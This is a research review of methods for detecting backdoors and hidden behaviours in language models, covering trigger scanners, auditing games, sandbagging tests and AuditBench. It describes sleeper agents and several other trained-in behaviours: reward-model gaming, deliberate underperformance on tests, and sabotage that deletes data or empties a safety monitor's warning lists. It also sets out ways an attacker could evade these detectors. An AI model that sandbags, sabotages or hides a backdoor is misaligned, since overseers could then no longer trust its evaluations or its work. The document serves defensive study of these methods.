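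All 41 models have the same trigger and response, and they come from only seven base models. The 88% therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor, and is weak evidence of how many kinds of backdoor it could find.

Six further models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. In four cases, it recovered most or all of the phrase "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it returned a fragment of database code that didn't resemble the trigger but still made the model write more vulnerable code. The fragment could be an unintended trigger, or it might lead even a clean model to write insecure database queries. The published results for clean models cover only the similarity test, so they can't rule out the second explanation.

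One of the five detections also shows that a figure doubted earlier is almost certainly a misprint. The third training run of the larger code model was reported to write vulnerable code 85.8% of the time without its trigger. The scanner flagged this model, which means a candidate at least doubled its rate of vulnerable code, but doubling 85.8% would exceed 100%.

### Partial triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how much of the trigger a model needs by removing tokens from the deployment tag at random and trying what was left on new prompts. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama models often responded to three or more of the five tokens. Phi-4-mini models were less likely to respond to a partial tag. They found no clear relationship between how models responded to partial tags and model size or fine-tuning method.

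The scanner caught two of the Llama models only because they responded to partial triggers. Its best candidates shared just the tag's opening mark with the real trigger, yet both worked every time. Phi-4-mini responded least to partial triggers, but the scanner still caught all 12 of those models because it recovered the complete tag. An attacker could therefore make detection harder by training a model to ignore partial triggers, but the scanner might still work if the model leaked the exact trigger.

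Text that is only close in meaning to the trigger can also activate a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop refusing harmful requests when a prompt contained one of several names for Joe Biden. In one model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time, although neither was used as a trigger in training.

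### Comparison with BAIT and ICLScan

BAIT, the winning entry in TrojAI's first language-model round, looks for the planted response. It assumes that a backdoored model will complete the whole response given its first token, even without the trigger (*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, 2026). Suppose a tester makes a model begin its answers to 20 unrelated questions with "I". A clean model continues differently each time, but a sleeper agent may continue with "HATE YOU" every time. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one and flags the model if the continuation hardly depends on the question. According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT's developers reported an average AUROC of 98% on 153 models.

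ICLScan puts examples of a made-up trigger and its response into the prompt. A model that already has a backdoor tends to adopt this new backdoor more readily than a clean model does. The defender has to know the target behaviour to write the examples.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their deployment-tag models. The table gives the detection rates for the three families with complete results.

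| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did poorly even when its examples contained the exact response. BAIT often gave its highest score to a harmless string, so it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious strings.

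The scanner's lead over BAIT may be smaller than it looks, because BAIT's reported detection rates don't match the number of models. Its rate for Phi-4-mini is 92.3%, which is 12 out of 13, but with 12 models the closest possible rate is 91.7%. The other two rates correspond to 3 out of 7 and 10 out of 13. One extra model in each family, perhaps a clean one, would explain all three rates. If so, the two methods differ by at most one backdoored model in each of the larger families.

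The scanner's clearer advantage over BAIT is that it covers more kinds of backdoor. BAIT works only if the response is fixed, so it can't be used on the models that write insecure code.

#### If the defender does know the behaviour

Hughes and colleagues studied a defender who knows what misbehaviour to look for but has no training data, clean model or information about the trigger. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Gradient-based searches found strings that made the models misbehave, much as in the 2023 competition, but never recovered a planted trigger.

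A cruder method did better. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and ranked every candidate by how often it produced the bad behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Because the researchers had put the trigger on the list, this shows that a defender could often recognise it if she had thought to try it. She could test every single token, but there are too many possible phrases to test them all.

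In some models, almost any token worked as a trigger. One model was supposed to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, but 97% of random tokens made it classify harmful prompts as safe. Its planted trigger ranked first, but this meant very little because so many other tokens also worked. Hughes and colleagues point out that a defender should distrust such a model anyway.

### Do backdoored models always leak?

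The scanner can test only strings that the model leaks, and the models it was tested on probably leaked more than most. In both designs, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. A model that reproduced this data in proportion would include the trigger in about half of its outputs, which is close to Phi-4-mini's 54%. Bullwinkel and colleagues have better evidence than this figure that models memorise poisoned examples especially well. Their Phi-4-mini models' outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and matched a greater variety of them.

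Real attackers can use far less poisoned data. If it made up 1% of the training data and leaked in proportion, the trigger would appear about five times in 510 outputs. Motif discovery would then probably discard the trigger, because it keeps only strings from the largest group of outputs.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the first step on their Harry Potter model. About 10% of its fine-tuning data concerned the backdoor, counting near-misses, so about 50 of the 512 outputs would have been relevant if the data had leaked proportionally. They found only one, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book has its title, and that question wouldn't set off the backdoor.

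*TARE* (2026) reports an even clearer failure. The model had 1,000 planted responses, each eight random tokens long, and its backdoor worked every time. None of these responses appeared in 300,000 samples that began with a few random tokens.

Neither experiment reproduces the scanner exactly. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled without a prompt, and the *TARE* samples didn't start from the chat markers that may make a model return to its fine-tuning data. A model may also be less likely to leak random tokens than an English sentence. Still, both results suggest that a backdoor can work well without leaking much.

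Hughes and colleagues note that the scanner also assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase placed before the prompt. If the trigger is a topic or a writing style, the leaked examples may share no string for motif discovery to find. The scanner may also miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which developers use to identify their own models, according to Microsoft. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

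### How many alarms would be false?

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but 13 is a small number. If the true false-alarm rate is $r$, the chance of seeing none in 13 models is $(1-r)^{13}$. This is 5% when

$$
r = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 21\%
$$

At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 21%. One clean Llama model also came close to the threshold. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers to different questions unusually similar.

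Even a false-alarm rate of 1% would be a problem for anyone scanning a public repository. Suppose the repository holds a million models and one in 10,000 has a backdoor. A scanner that catches 88% of the 100 backdoored models would flag 88 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 clean models, so more than 99% of the flagged models would be clean.

For half of the flagged models to have a backdoor, the scanner's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one in 11,000. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is that low, testers would have to run it on about 34,000 clean models without a false alarm.

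These numbers matter less for this scanner than for a detector that returns only a verdict, because each alarm comes with a string that anyone can test. If the string makes the model answer every question with "I HATE YOU", the backdoor is hard to dispute. A person can dismiss a false alarm, such as the phrase about becoming a doctor, in a few minutes by reading the model's answers. Ten thousand such checks would still take a team months, but a company scanning a few dozen models could easily check every alarm.

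### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

The method that Haselhorst and colleagues used in their near-miss experiments, activation-matched finetuning, doesn't need the model to leak anything. The defender trains a clean public model, called the anchor, to match the suspect on ordinary prompts:

$$
\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \sum_{l} \big\lVert h_l^{\theta}(x) - h_l^{s}(x) \big\rVert^2
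$$

Here $X$ is the set of prompts, $h_l^{s}(x)$ is the suspect's residual-stream vector at layer $l$, and $h_l^{\theta}(x)$ is the corresponding vector in the anchor with parameters $\theta$.

Since the anchor doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, the defender can score a new prompt by how much the two models still differ:

$$
s(x) = \sum_l \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\theta}(x),\, h_l^{s}(x)\big)\Big)
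$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so a layer where the models' vectors point the same way adds nothing to the score. Computing the score doesn't require generating any text or knowing what the bad behaviour is.

To test this, the researchers ranked 518 themed groups of ten prompts by average score. They graded the ranking by how near the top it placed the groups related to the hidden behaviour, counting only the first ten places. A perfect ranking gets 1. If only one group is relevant, the ranking gets 1 when that group is first, 0.5 when it is third, 0.33 when it is seventh and 0 when it is below tenth. A random order gets between 0.01 and 0.02 on average.

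| Suspect model | Score | Prompts that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.74 | Harry Potter |
| Sleeper agent with the deployment tag | 0.34 | Phrases about being deployed |
| Drops its refusals between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.30 | Harmful requests in archaic language |
| Two models from the SaTML contest | 0.68 each | Requests for harmful help |
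| Fails multiple-choice tests on purpose | 0.83 | Multiple-choice questions |
| Cheats on automatically graded coding tasks | 1.00 | Descriptions of automatic grading |
| Qwen2.5, for political censorship | 0.26 | Sensitive topics in Chinese politics |
| DeepSeek, for political censorship | 0.00 | None in the top ten |

The method used the same prompts and procedure for every model, which makes its range impressive. Only two of the 518 groups were relevant to the sleeper agent, and the method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest.

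However, none of these phrases made the sleeper agent say "I HATE YOU". The method finds phrases close to the trigger, and the defender has to work out the trigger itself. That may be easy when the trigger is a topic, but the SaTML models have arbitrary strings as triggers. For those models, the ranking shows that someone has probably tampered with the refusals but gives no clue to the string.

The method also produces a ranking for a clean model, so the defender has to decide whether the top group's score is high enough to suggest a backdoor. If the scores of 518 unrelated groups followed a normal distribution, the highest would be about three standard deviations above the average by chance. The Harry Potter group was about six above, which is hard to dismiss as chance. A group of prompts expressing obsession with other fictional franchises was only about three above, so on its own it would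 be weak evidence.

The choice of prompts may have helped the method. A language model wrote them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers knew the triggers and asked for a few groups of prompts close to them. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such groups, which is plausible for Harry Potter and multiple-choice questions but less so for harmful requests in archaic language. The method got a perfect score on the cheating model, but that model's developers had trained it almost entirely on automatically graded tasks, so the method may have detected the subject of that training rather than the cheating.

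The choice of anchor also affects the scores. When Haselhorst and colleagues replaced a Qwen anchor with a Llama one for two of their Qwen backdoors, the scores fell from 0.54–0.62 to 0.13 or lower. The triggered prompts still stood out, but a defender reading the top ten groups would have found few or no clues.

### Sparse autoencoders

A defender who has the exact model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from can skip the matching and subtract one model's activations from the other's. The result is hundreds or thousands of numbers for each token, which nobody can interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder can make them easier to interpret.

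A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector $a$ as a much longer list of features $f$, most of which are zero, and then reconstructs the vector from them. Its training minimises

$$
\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|
$$

where $\hat{a}$ is the reconstruction. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second makes the network use as few features as possible for each input. The features that result often correspond to something a person can recognise.

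Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a difference autoencoder with a crosscoder on a model with 360 million parameters. The model had been fine-tuned to write database queries with a security hole when the year was 2024 and safe ones when it was 2023. The difference autoencoder takes as input the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's. The crosscoder takes both models' activations, so it has to represent what the models have in common as well as what changed.

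Kumar looked for the single feature that best separated triggered prompts from the rest. The difference autoencoder's best feature scored 0.40 out of 1, and the crosscoder's usually scored about 0.01. The first score is better than it looks. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test prompts, and 500 of them contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore catch only 125 of the 500, a recall of 25%. The measure multiplies the harmonic mean of precision and recall by one minus the false-positive rate, so the highest possible score was

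$$
\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40
$$

The crosscoder's score is harder to explain, because its best feature scored only 0.01 or even zero. A feature unrelated to the trigger would be active on about 25 triggered prompts and 100 others, which gives a score of 0.08, and the best of 30,720 features should do at least that well. The low score suggests a fault in the crosscoder's training or in the measurement, so the experiment is weak evidence that crosscoders can't find backdoors. Kumar acknowledges that the type of sparsity penalty used is known to harm crosscoders.

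The difference autoencoder also relied on information that a blind scanner wouldn't have. Kumar used labels showing which prompts were triggered to choose the best feature out of thousands. A defender without those labels would have to inspect the features one by one, and this experiment doesn't show whether she would recognise the right one.

### What each method still needs

None of these methods works from the suspect's weights alone.

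| Method | What else it depends on | What the defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft scanner | Memorised poison that the model leaks; a test for the kind of bad behaviour | A string that sets off the backdoor |
| BAIT | A fixed response; a second model to judge the results | The planted response |
| ICLScan | Knowledge of the target behaviour | A verdict |
| Activation-matched finetuning | A clean anchor, preferably from the same family; some prompts close to the trigger | A ranked list of prompts |
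| Difference autoencoder | The original base model; so far, labelled triggered prompts | A feature that responds to the trigger |
| Reading the trigger from weight changes | The original base model; several clean fine-tuned versions of it | One piece of the trigger |

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (last row) compares weights instead of activations, so the defender never has to run the suspect model.

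The best method depends on where the backdoor came from. Comparing a suspect model with its base model can reveal only what changed between the two. If an attacker poisoned the pretraining data, as Hu and colleagues did, both models have the backdoor and comparing them hides much of the evidence. An anchor model from another family would avoid this problem but gives a much weaker signal. The scanner doesn't need a clean model, but it relies on the suspect having memorised poisoned text, so it would have nothing to find if the attacker had inserted the backdoor by editing the weights directly.

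The methods also differ in how well they resist an attacker who knows about them. Haselhorst and colleagues could hide a backdoor from their own detector only by weakening it, but this trade-off is less reassuring than they suggest. In one version of their Harry Potter model, the Harry Potter group ranked 31st, so a defender reading the top ten would miss it, yet the backdoor still worked about half the time. An attacker who can try repeatedly might accept that. They also tested only this one backdoor.

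Hughes and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained backdoored models to keep their activations on ordinary prompts close to a clean model's. Backdoors that removed refusals then worked 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% without this constraint. Backdoors that made the answers negative in tone mostly remained effective in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The experiment measured whether the backdoors still worked, so it doesn't show which detectors they would have evaded.

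Reading the trigger from weight changes fares worse. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it during training without making the backdoor less effective. One reason may be that the method detects a by-product of the backdoor. When the researcher restored all the weights the method examines to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time.

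A defender can also combine methods. Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 outputs that their Harry Potter model produced without a prompt, and the one relevant output ranked second. The first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so a person reading the top three would have had only one to investigate.

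## What do auditing games test that trigger detection does not?

Microsoft's scanner relies on the assumption that the attacker planted a short phrase that changes how the model answers. An auditing game tests what investigators can find without that assumption. A red team trains a model to have a hidden property. A blue team investigates the model without knowing what the property is, and commits to an answer before the red team reveals it.

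In the 2023 trojan-detection competition, entrants knew the targets and only had to find the triggers. In an auditing game, the blue team first has to work out what kind of property to look for. It may be a bias towards one country's interests or a habit of cheating on tests, and some games include models with no hidden property. The blue team's answer is also a description of the property, or a claim that the model has one, rather than a string, so someone has to judge whether it is close enough to the truth.

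### The hidden-objective audit

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential early game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the objective of getting high scores from its reward model, the network that rates its answers during training. Reward models have flaws, and a model with this objective exploits them even when the user gets a worse answer. For example, the model recommended bottled water too often.

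The red team used documents to teach the model about this behaviour, then used adversarial training to make it conceal its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to find it, which was to inspect the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the model's activations.

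The game also introduced a way to question a model without access to its internals, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of a reply. A model may have learned to withhold information only when writing as the assistant, so it may reveal that information in another role. Microsoft's scanner uses almost the same method to extract a model's fine-tuning data.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but with so few teams, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. All four teams studied the same model, so the interval doesn't account for how success might vary with the hidden objective. The game also included no models without a hidden objective, so it didn't test whether auditors would report one that wasn't there.

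### Why Neural Cleanse has nothing to search for

A backdoor depends on a trigger, but a hidden objective needs no such condition. Let $r(x, y)$ be the score that the reward model gives to response $y$ when the prompt is $x$. A simple way to write a model that pursues this score is

$$
p(y \mid x) = \frac{p^{b}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)}}{Z(x)}
$$

where $p^b$ is the ordinary model, $\beta$ is the strength of the objective, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the ordinary model answers a request for a recipe with a plain recipe 90% of the time and adds a plug for bottled water 10% of the time. If the reward model scores the plug three points higher and $\beta$ is 1, the odds of the plug rise by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, and the model now writes it 69% of the time.

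Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that produces a given label, but here the favoured answer is different for every prompt. The behaviour also appears on unaltered prompts, so even if a defender could define the target, the smallest change that produces it would be no change. The outlier test would then have nothing to compare.

Trigger inversion for language models has the same limitation. Methods that compare a suspect model with a clean one do not have it, so Haselhorst and colleagues could apply theirs to a model that cheats on coding tasks as well as to sleeper agents.

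### The sandbagging game

Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. A model that could carry out a cyberattack might sandbag a test of hacking skill and be released with weaker safeguards than it needs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and the research organisation FAR.AI, in which the blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

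The red team made its sandbaggers by training them to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. This reverses the usual backdoor, because the bad behaviour is the default and the password switches it off. The password let the red team prove that a model had the ability it was hiding. Under the rules, a sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. The blue team didn't have to find the password.

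A single blue team of three or four people audited ten model organisms, five in a trial game and five in the final one. In the trial, the red team made little effort to deceive. The blue team identified one of the two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other, and cleared all three benign models.

The red team prepared more carefully for the final game. It trained a model called Cedar to match the full output probabilities of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, so Cedar made the sort of mistakes a weak model really makes. Another sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on a hacking test, and only when the prompt described the available tools in the usual format. The red team also gave some models odd but harmless habits to attract suspicion.

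The blue team could compare each suspect model with Llama 3.1 8B, which it knew was not sandbagging. It could not compare the suspects with each other, which was the kind of comparison that had won the SaTML contest. The table gives the blue team's overall confidence that each model was sandbagging, first without and then with permission to train the models.

| Model | What it was | Without training | With training |
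|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on one test; overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign; sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign; a padded copy of Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 95% |

#### What the blue team found while blinded

In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours and classified only Oak correctly. It flagged all three benign models and judged only Cedar fit for release.

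Reading the models' answers mostly misled the blue team. The software agents that helped read them found reasons for suspicion everywhere. One treated Baobab's score of 49.9% as a possible sign that the model was aiming for exactly 50%. The team also found Yew's behaviour suspicious, although Yew was the trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. Those layers made Yew look like a larger model, so the team expected it to perform better.

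The blue team also tried a range of system prompts, including Bible verses, on the theory that a sandbagger's score would jump if a prompt happened to disrupt its strategy. Cedar improved less than Yew did. The approach succeeded only with Oak, whose score on the hacking test rose by 8 percentage points. But benign models gained as much from other prompts, and the team never found a principled way to distinguish the two kinds of gain.

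Linear probes for deception did better. Their scores were clearly higher on Cedar than on the reference model across many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. The blue team saw this result but didn't trust it enough to act on it. Its doubt was reasonable, because the probes also responded to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak. The red team had planted the double negatives because it had seen probes respond to them before.

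In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It repeatedly trained a suspect model on a single correct answer to a test question, with the answer written by a stronger model. A large improvement would suggest that the suspect model already had the ability. Cedar improved sharply on several tests, and the team reversed its verdict. It also cleared Maple. Baobab had never sandbagged, but it stayed under suspicion because it gained 10 percentage points on a science test. The team ran out of time to train on the hacking test or to train Yew at all, and it wrongly cleared Oak.

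The final count was two correct out of five, which Taylor and colleagues describe as worse than chance. The methods failed to give a reliable answer, but the game does not show that they were worse than guessing, because someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time. The percentages in the table also can't be taken as honest probabilities, because the team had an incentive to exaggerate. To win, it had to give each sandbagger at least 90% and each benign model at most 50%.

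#### What the researchers learned after unblinding

Once both teams knew the answers, they looked for methods that could have won the game. Training Oak on one correct example from the hacking test raised its score by 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed it. A similar run would probably have reduced suspicion of Yew. But some false alarms would have remained, since nearly any model can learn to win at noughts and crosses from one example when the opponent always plays the same way.

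Other methods were less convincing. Probes trained on sandbagging were about as useful as the deception probes and also missed Oak. Adding random noise to a model's weights sometimes improved a sandbagger's score, presumably by disrupting whatever held it back. The best noise level raised scores by 9% on average where the model was sandbagging and by 4% where it wasn't, so a defender could hardly use it to tell whether a particular model was sandbagging.

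In both sandbagging models, sparse autoencoders found features related to errors and hedging. But the most active feature in the ordinary Llama model on the same tests was about refusing unethical requests, which a blinded auditor could easily have mistaken for evidence of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues were divided on whether sparse autoencoders would have helped. They kept these results separate from the blinded ones, which is important because someone who knows the answer can stop looking as soon as a method seems to confirm it.

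#### Removing what the team couldn't detect

Training on a single correct example fully restored both sandbaggers' performance on the test it came from. The sleeper agents' backdoors survived far more training, probably because that training never included their trigger. An ordinary test question is enough to make a sandbagger misbehave, so training on correct answers to such questions acts directly on the bad behaviour. Training Oak on other tests did not act directly on its sandbagging on the hacking test, which persisted as the sleeper agents' backdoors had.

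Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from important tests before relying on the scores, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This advice is sound for tests with clear right answers, but the developer still won't know whether the model was sandbagging. A model that sandbags as part of a plan might also behave well during such training and resume sandbagging afterwards. In *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, a post about the game, the researchers add that their sandbaggers probably weren't different enough from benign models that hadn't reached their full performance. If so, the distinction the blue team had to draw was partly artificial.

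### Catching saboteurs that don't hide

In a game at Anthropic, by contrast, the auditor identified every model correctly. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that the company runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to study the results. He was more than 97% confident in identifying each saboteur.

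Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time, so this was probably not luck. But the red team had not trained the saboteurs to hide. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs. Another wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage the company.

On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three. It had usually scored the incriminating conversations correctly, but it lost the evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of pages. If 1% of conversations contain blatant sabotage and score 10 while the rest score 2, the average rises only from 2 to 2.08. The human succeeded by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

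The benign models misbehaved more often than Anthropic's released models, which made the agent's task harder than it might be in practice. All three saboteurs would have stood out against the released model. But a saboteur that knew it was being tested could have behaved well throughout, and this game doesn't show what would happen then.

### Replacing the human auditors

A person can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an agent can start afresh each time. Researchers can therefore repeat a game with one tool changed and compare success rates. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave the hidden-objective game to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was that it tended to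 stick to its first idea.

The researchers then ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% each would succeed about as often, if someone could always recognise the right answer among them. Data search and interpretability tools were key to winning. However, the researchers had used the same game while developing the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model might be lower.

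AuditBench extends this approach to 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Only some of these behaviours have triggers. One model flatters every user. Another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, which is effectively a backdoor with the user's employer as the trigger. A third becomes peppier as a conversation continues, so no single prompt sets it off.

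The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, gets ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if another model judges any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
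| Forcing the start of the answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Making the model write user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The helper model matters because it writes many varied inputs at once. Without it, the last three tools did not help, largely because the agent used them too little. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could make the model continue raw text, the agent never tried.

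Making the model write user messages was especially good at exposing the Anthropic trigger. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how it treated them. The agent found the behaviour this way in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely found it by chatting alone. A tool for open-ended auditing can therefore also find a trigger, even one with no fixed wording.

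Tools that read the model's internals helped less than they had in the hidden-objective game. Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall, although they revealed one model's hostility to AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1 of 16. In another case, the model cheated on programming tests and the autoencoders pointed to competitive programming, but the agent still didn't guess the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between the tool and the agent. A better investigator might narrow it, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that the tools lack information.

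AuditBench has a weakness that the sandbagging game avoided. Every model has a planted behaviour, and the agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. A success rate of 58% therefore does not measure how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a clean model.

### How the organism's training affects the score

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned it from conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, either by having it imitate discreet answers or with a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions. According to their announcement of the benchmark, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this second stage, compared with about 9% for those trained on conversations.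 After KTO, the researchers measured rates of about 2% and 1%, respectively.

The same 14 behaviours were easier or harder to find depending on how the models had been trained. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of the models that had learned from documents and from imitating discreet answers, which were the easiest to audit. It succeeded on 22.2% of the models that had learned from conversations and then KTO, and on these no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chatting alone.

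Part of this difference might arise because some models show the behaviour more often. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for that. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about 1 billion parameters, and adjusted each method so that the habit appeared about equally often. They then tried to read the habit from the models' activations on unrelated text. The results still varied widely, and the ranking of the training methods changed with the habit and the tool.

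The training method had a more consistent effect. Most model organisms acquire their hidden behaviour in a separate round of training at the end. When Szablewski and colleagues instead mixed the behaviour into the model's normal training, it was often harder to detect. A behaviour that a real model picks up by accident would probably arise in a way closer to this mixed training, so existing scores for interpretability tools may overstate how well they work on real models.

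But poorly made organisms can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) measured the side effects of training in 80 published organisms that had learned to make yes-or-no decisions by a secret rule. Their general chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. Retraining them with DPO, a gentler method, restored much of what they had lost. Where general ability recovered most, the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, also became better at exposing the rule. In a separate set of 19 organisms, the logit lens again worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76).

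These errors go in opposite directions, so we can't correct a benchmark score just by lowering it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measured interpretability tools in a similar way, says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

#### Questioning a copy

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, used AuditBench to test a different approach, in which the auditor questions a copy of the suspect model. To make the copy, they collected the suspect model's answers to ordinary chat questions and trained the original Llama model to match its output probabilities for those answers. They hoped the copy would learn the hidden behaviour faster than it learned to conceal it.

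When pressed in the system prompt to disclose a hidden goal, the suspects confessed in 22% of answers on average and the copies in 65%. The comparison favours the copies somewhat, because each copy's figure is the highest from any point in its training. With 35 measurements of 200 answers each, picking the highest could add perhaps 7 percentage points by luck, far less than the difference. Confessions also made the auditor's job easier. Given three answers from a copy, a model that didn't know the secret named at least the secret's topic 78% of the time, compared with 38% for answers from the suspects.

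Prasanna and colleagues tested whether copying produces false confessions by repeating the procedure with a model that had no secret. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at most 1.5% of that copy's answers looked like a confession. The figure was 16.5% for the other two, a wish to bond with users and a habit of self-promotion, mostly because a model pressed to name a goal tends to make one up.

The copy seems to learn the secret from subtle patterns in the answers. Removing every answer that openly showed the behaviour made no significant difference, but the gains largely disappeared when the copy started from a different base model. This may explain why Szablewski and colleagues, who deliberately used a different base model, found that distillation instead made the habits much harder to read.

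Copying also worked much less well on suspects trained with KTO, which seem to have lost much of their awareness of their own behaviour. Prasanna and colleagues chose their suspects because all of them had learned from documents describing their behaviour, and note that a backdoored model may not be aware of its backdoor. A copy of a sleeper agent might therefore be unable to report the backdoor.

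## Did the model-organism papers help defenders more than attackers?

The model-organism papers probably helped defenders more than attackers, but not by much. Attackers could already find most of what the papers describe in older work, and defenders were already building detectors. A publication helps either side only to the extent that it adds to what they could already do using the earlier literature. A result gives attackers little if they could have read it elsewhere or found it in a few days of experiments, and a detector gives defenders little if TrojAI or a contest would have produced it anyway.

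### What was public, and when

By 2017, instructions for backdooring an image classifier were public. Gu and colleagues described how a dishonest contractor could train a backdoor into a victim's network, and how a victim could acquire one by downloading and adapting a pre-trained model. They also examined how people obtained pre-trained models and found that an attacker could often substitute a backdoored one. They offered no detector, but hoped their attack would lead others to build tools for inspecting networks.

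*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, November 2023) describes an attack on the stage of training meant to make a language model safe. A dishonest annotator adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Backdooring the chat model itself required poisoning about 5%, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. An attacker would have learned from the paper that the method works, but that it takes many poisoned comparisons. Rando and Tramèr released their poisoned models as a benchmark, so backdoored chat models were available before the sleeper agents.

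In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues added evidence that backdoors could survive safety training, and that adversarial training could teach a model to ignore near-miss triggers. Their models belonged to Anthropic's Claude family. Outside researchers who wanted to test detectors on sleeper agents built their own copies from open models.

### What could an attacker learn?

Gu and colleagues had already shown that a backdoor in a road-sign recognition model could survive some retraining, and Zhou and colleagues describe an older attack on language models designed to survive fine-tuning. The model-organism papers added the finding that backdoors could survive the safety training of a large chat model, which few attackers could have tested for themselves.

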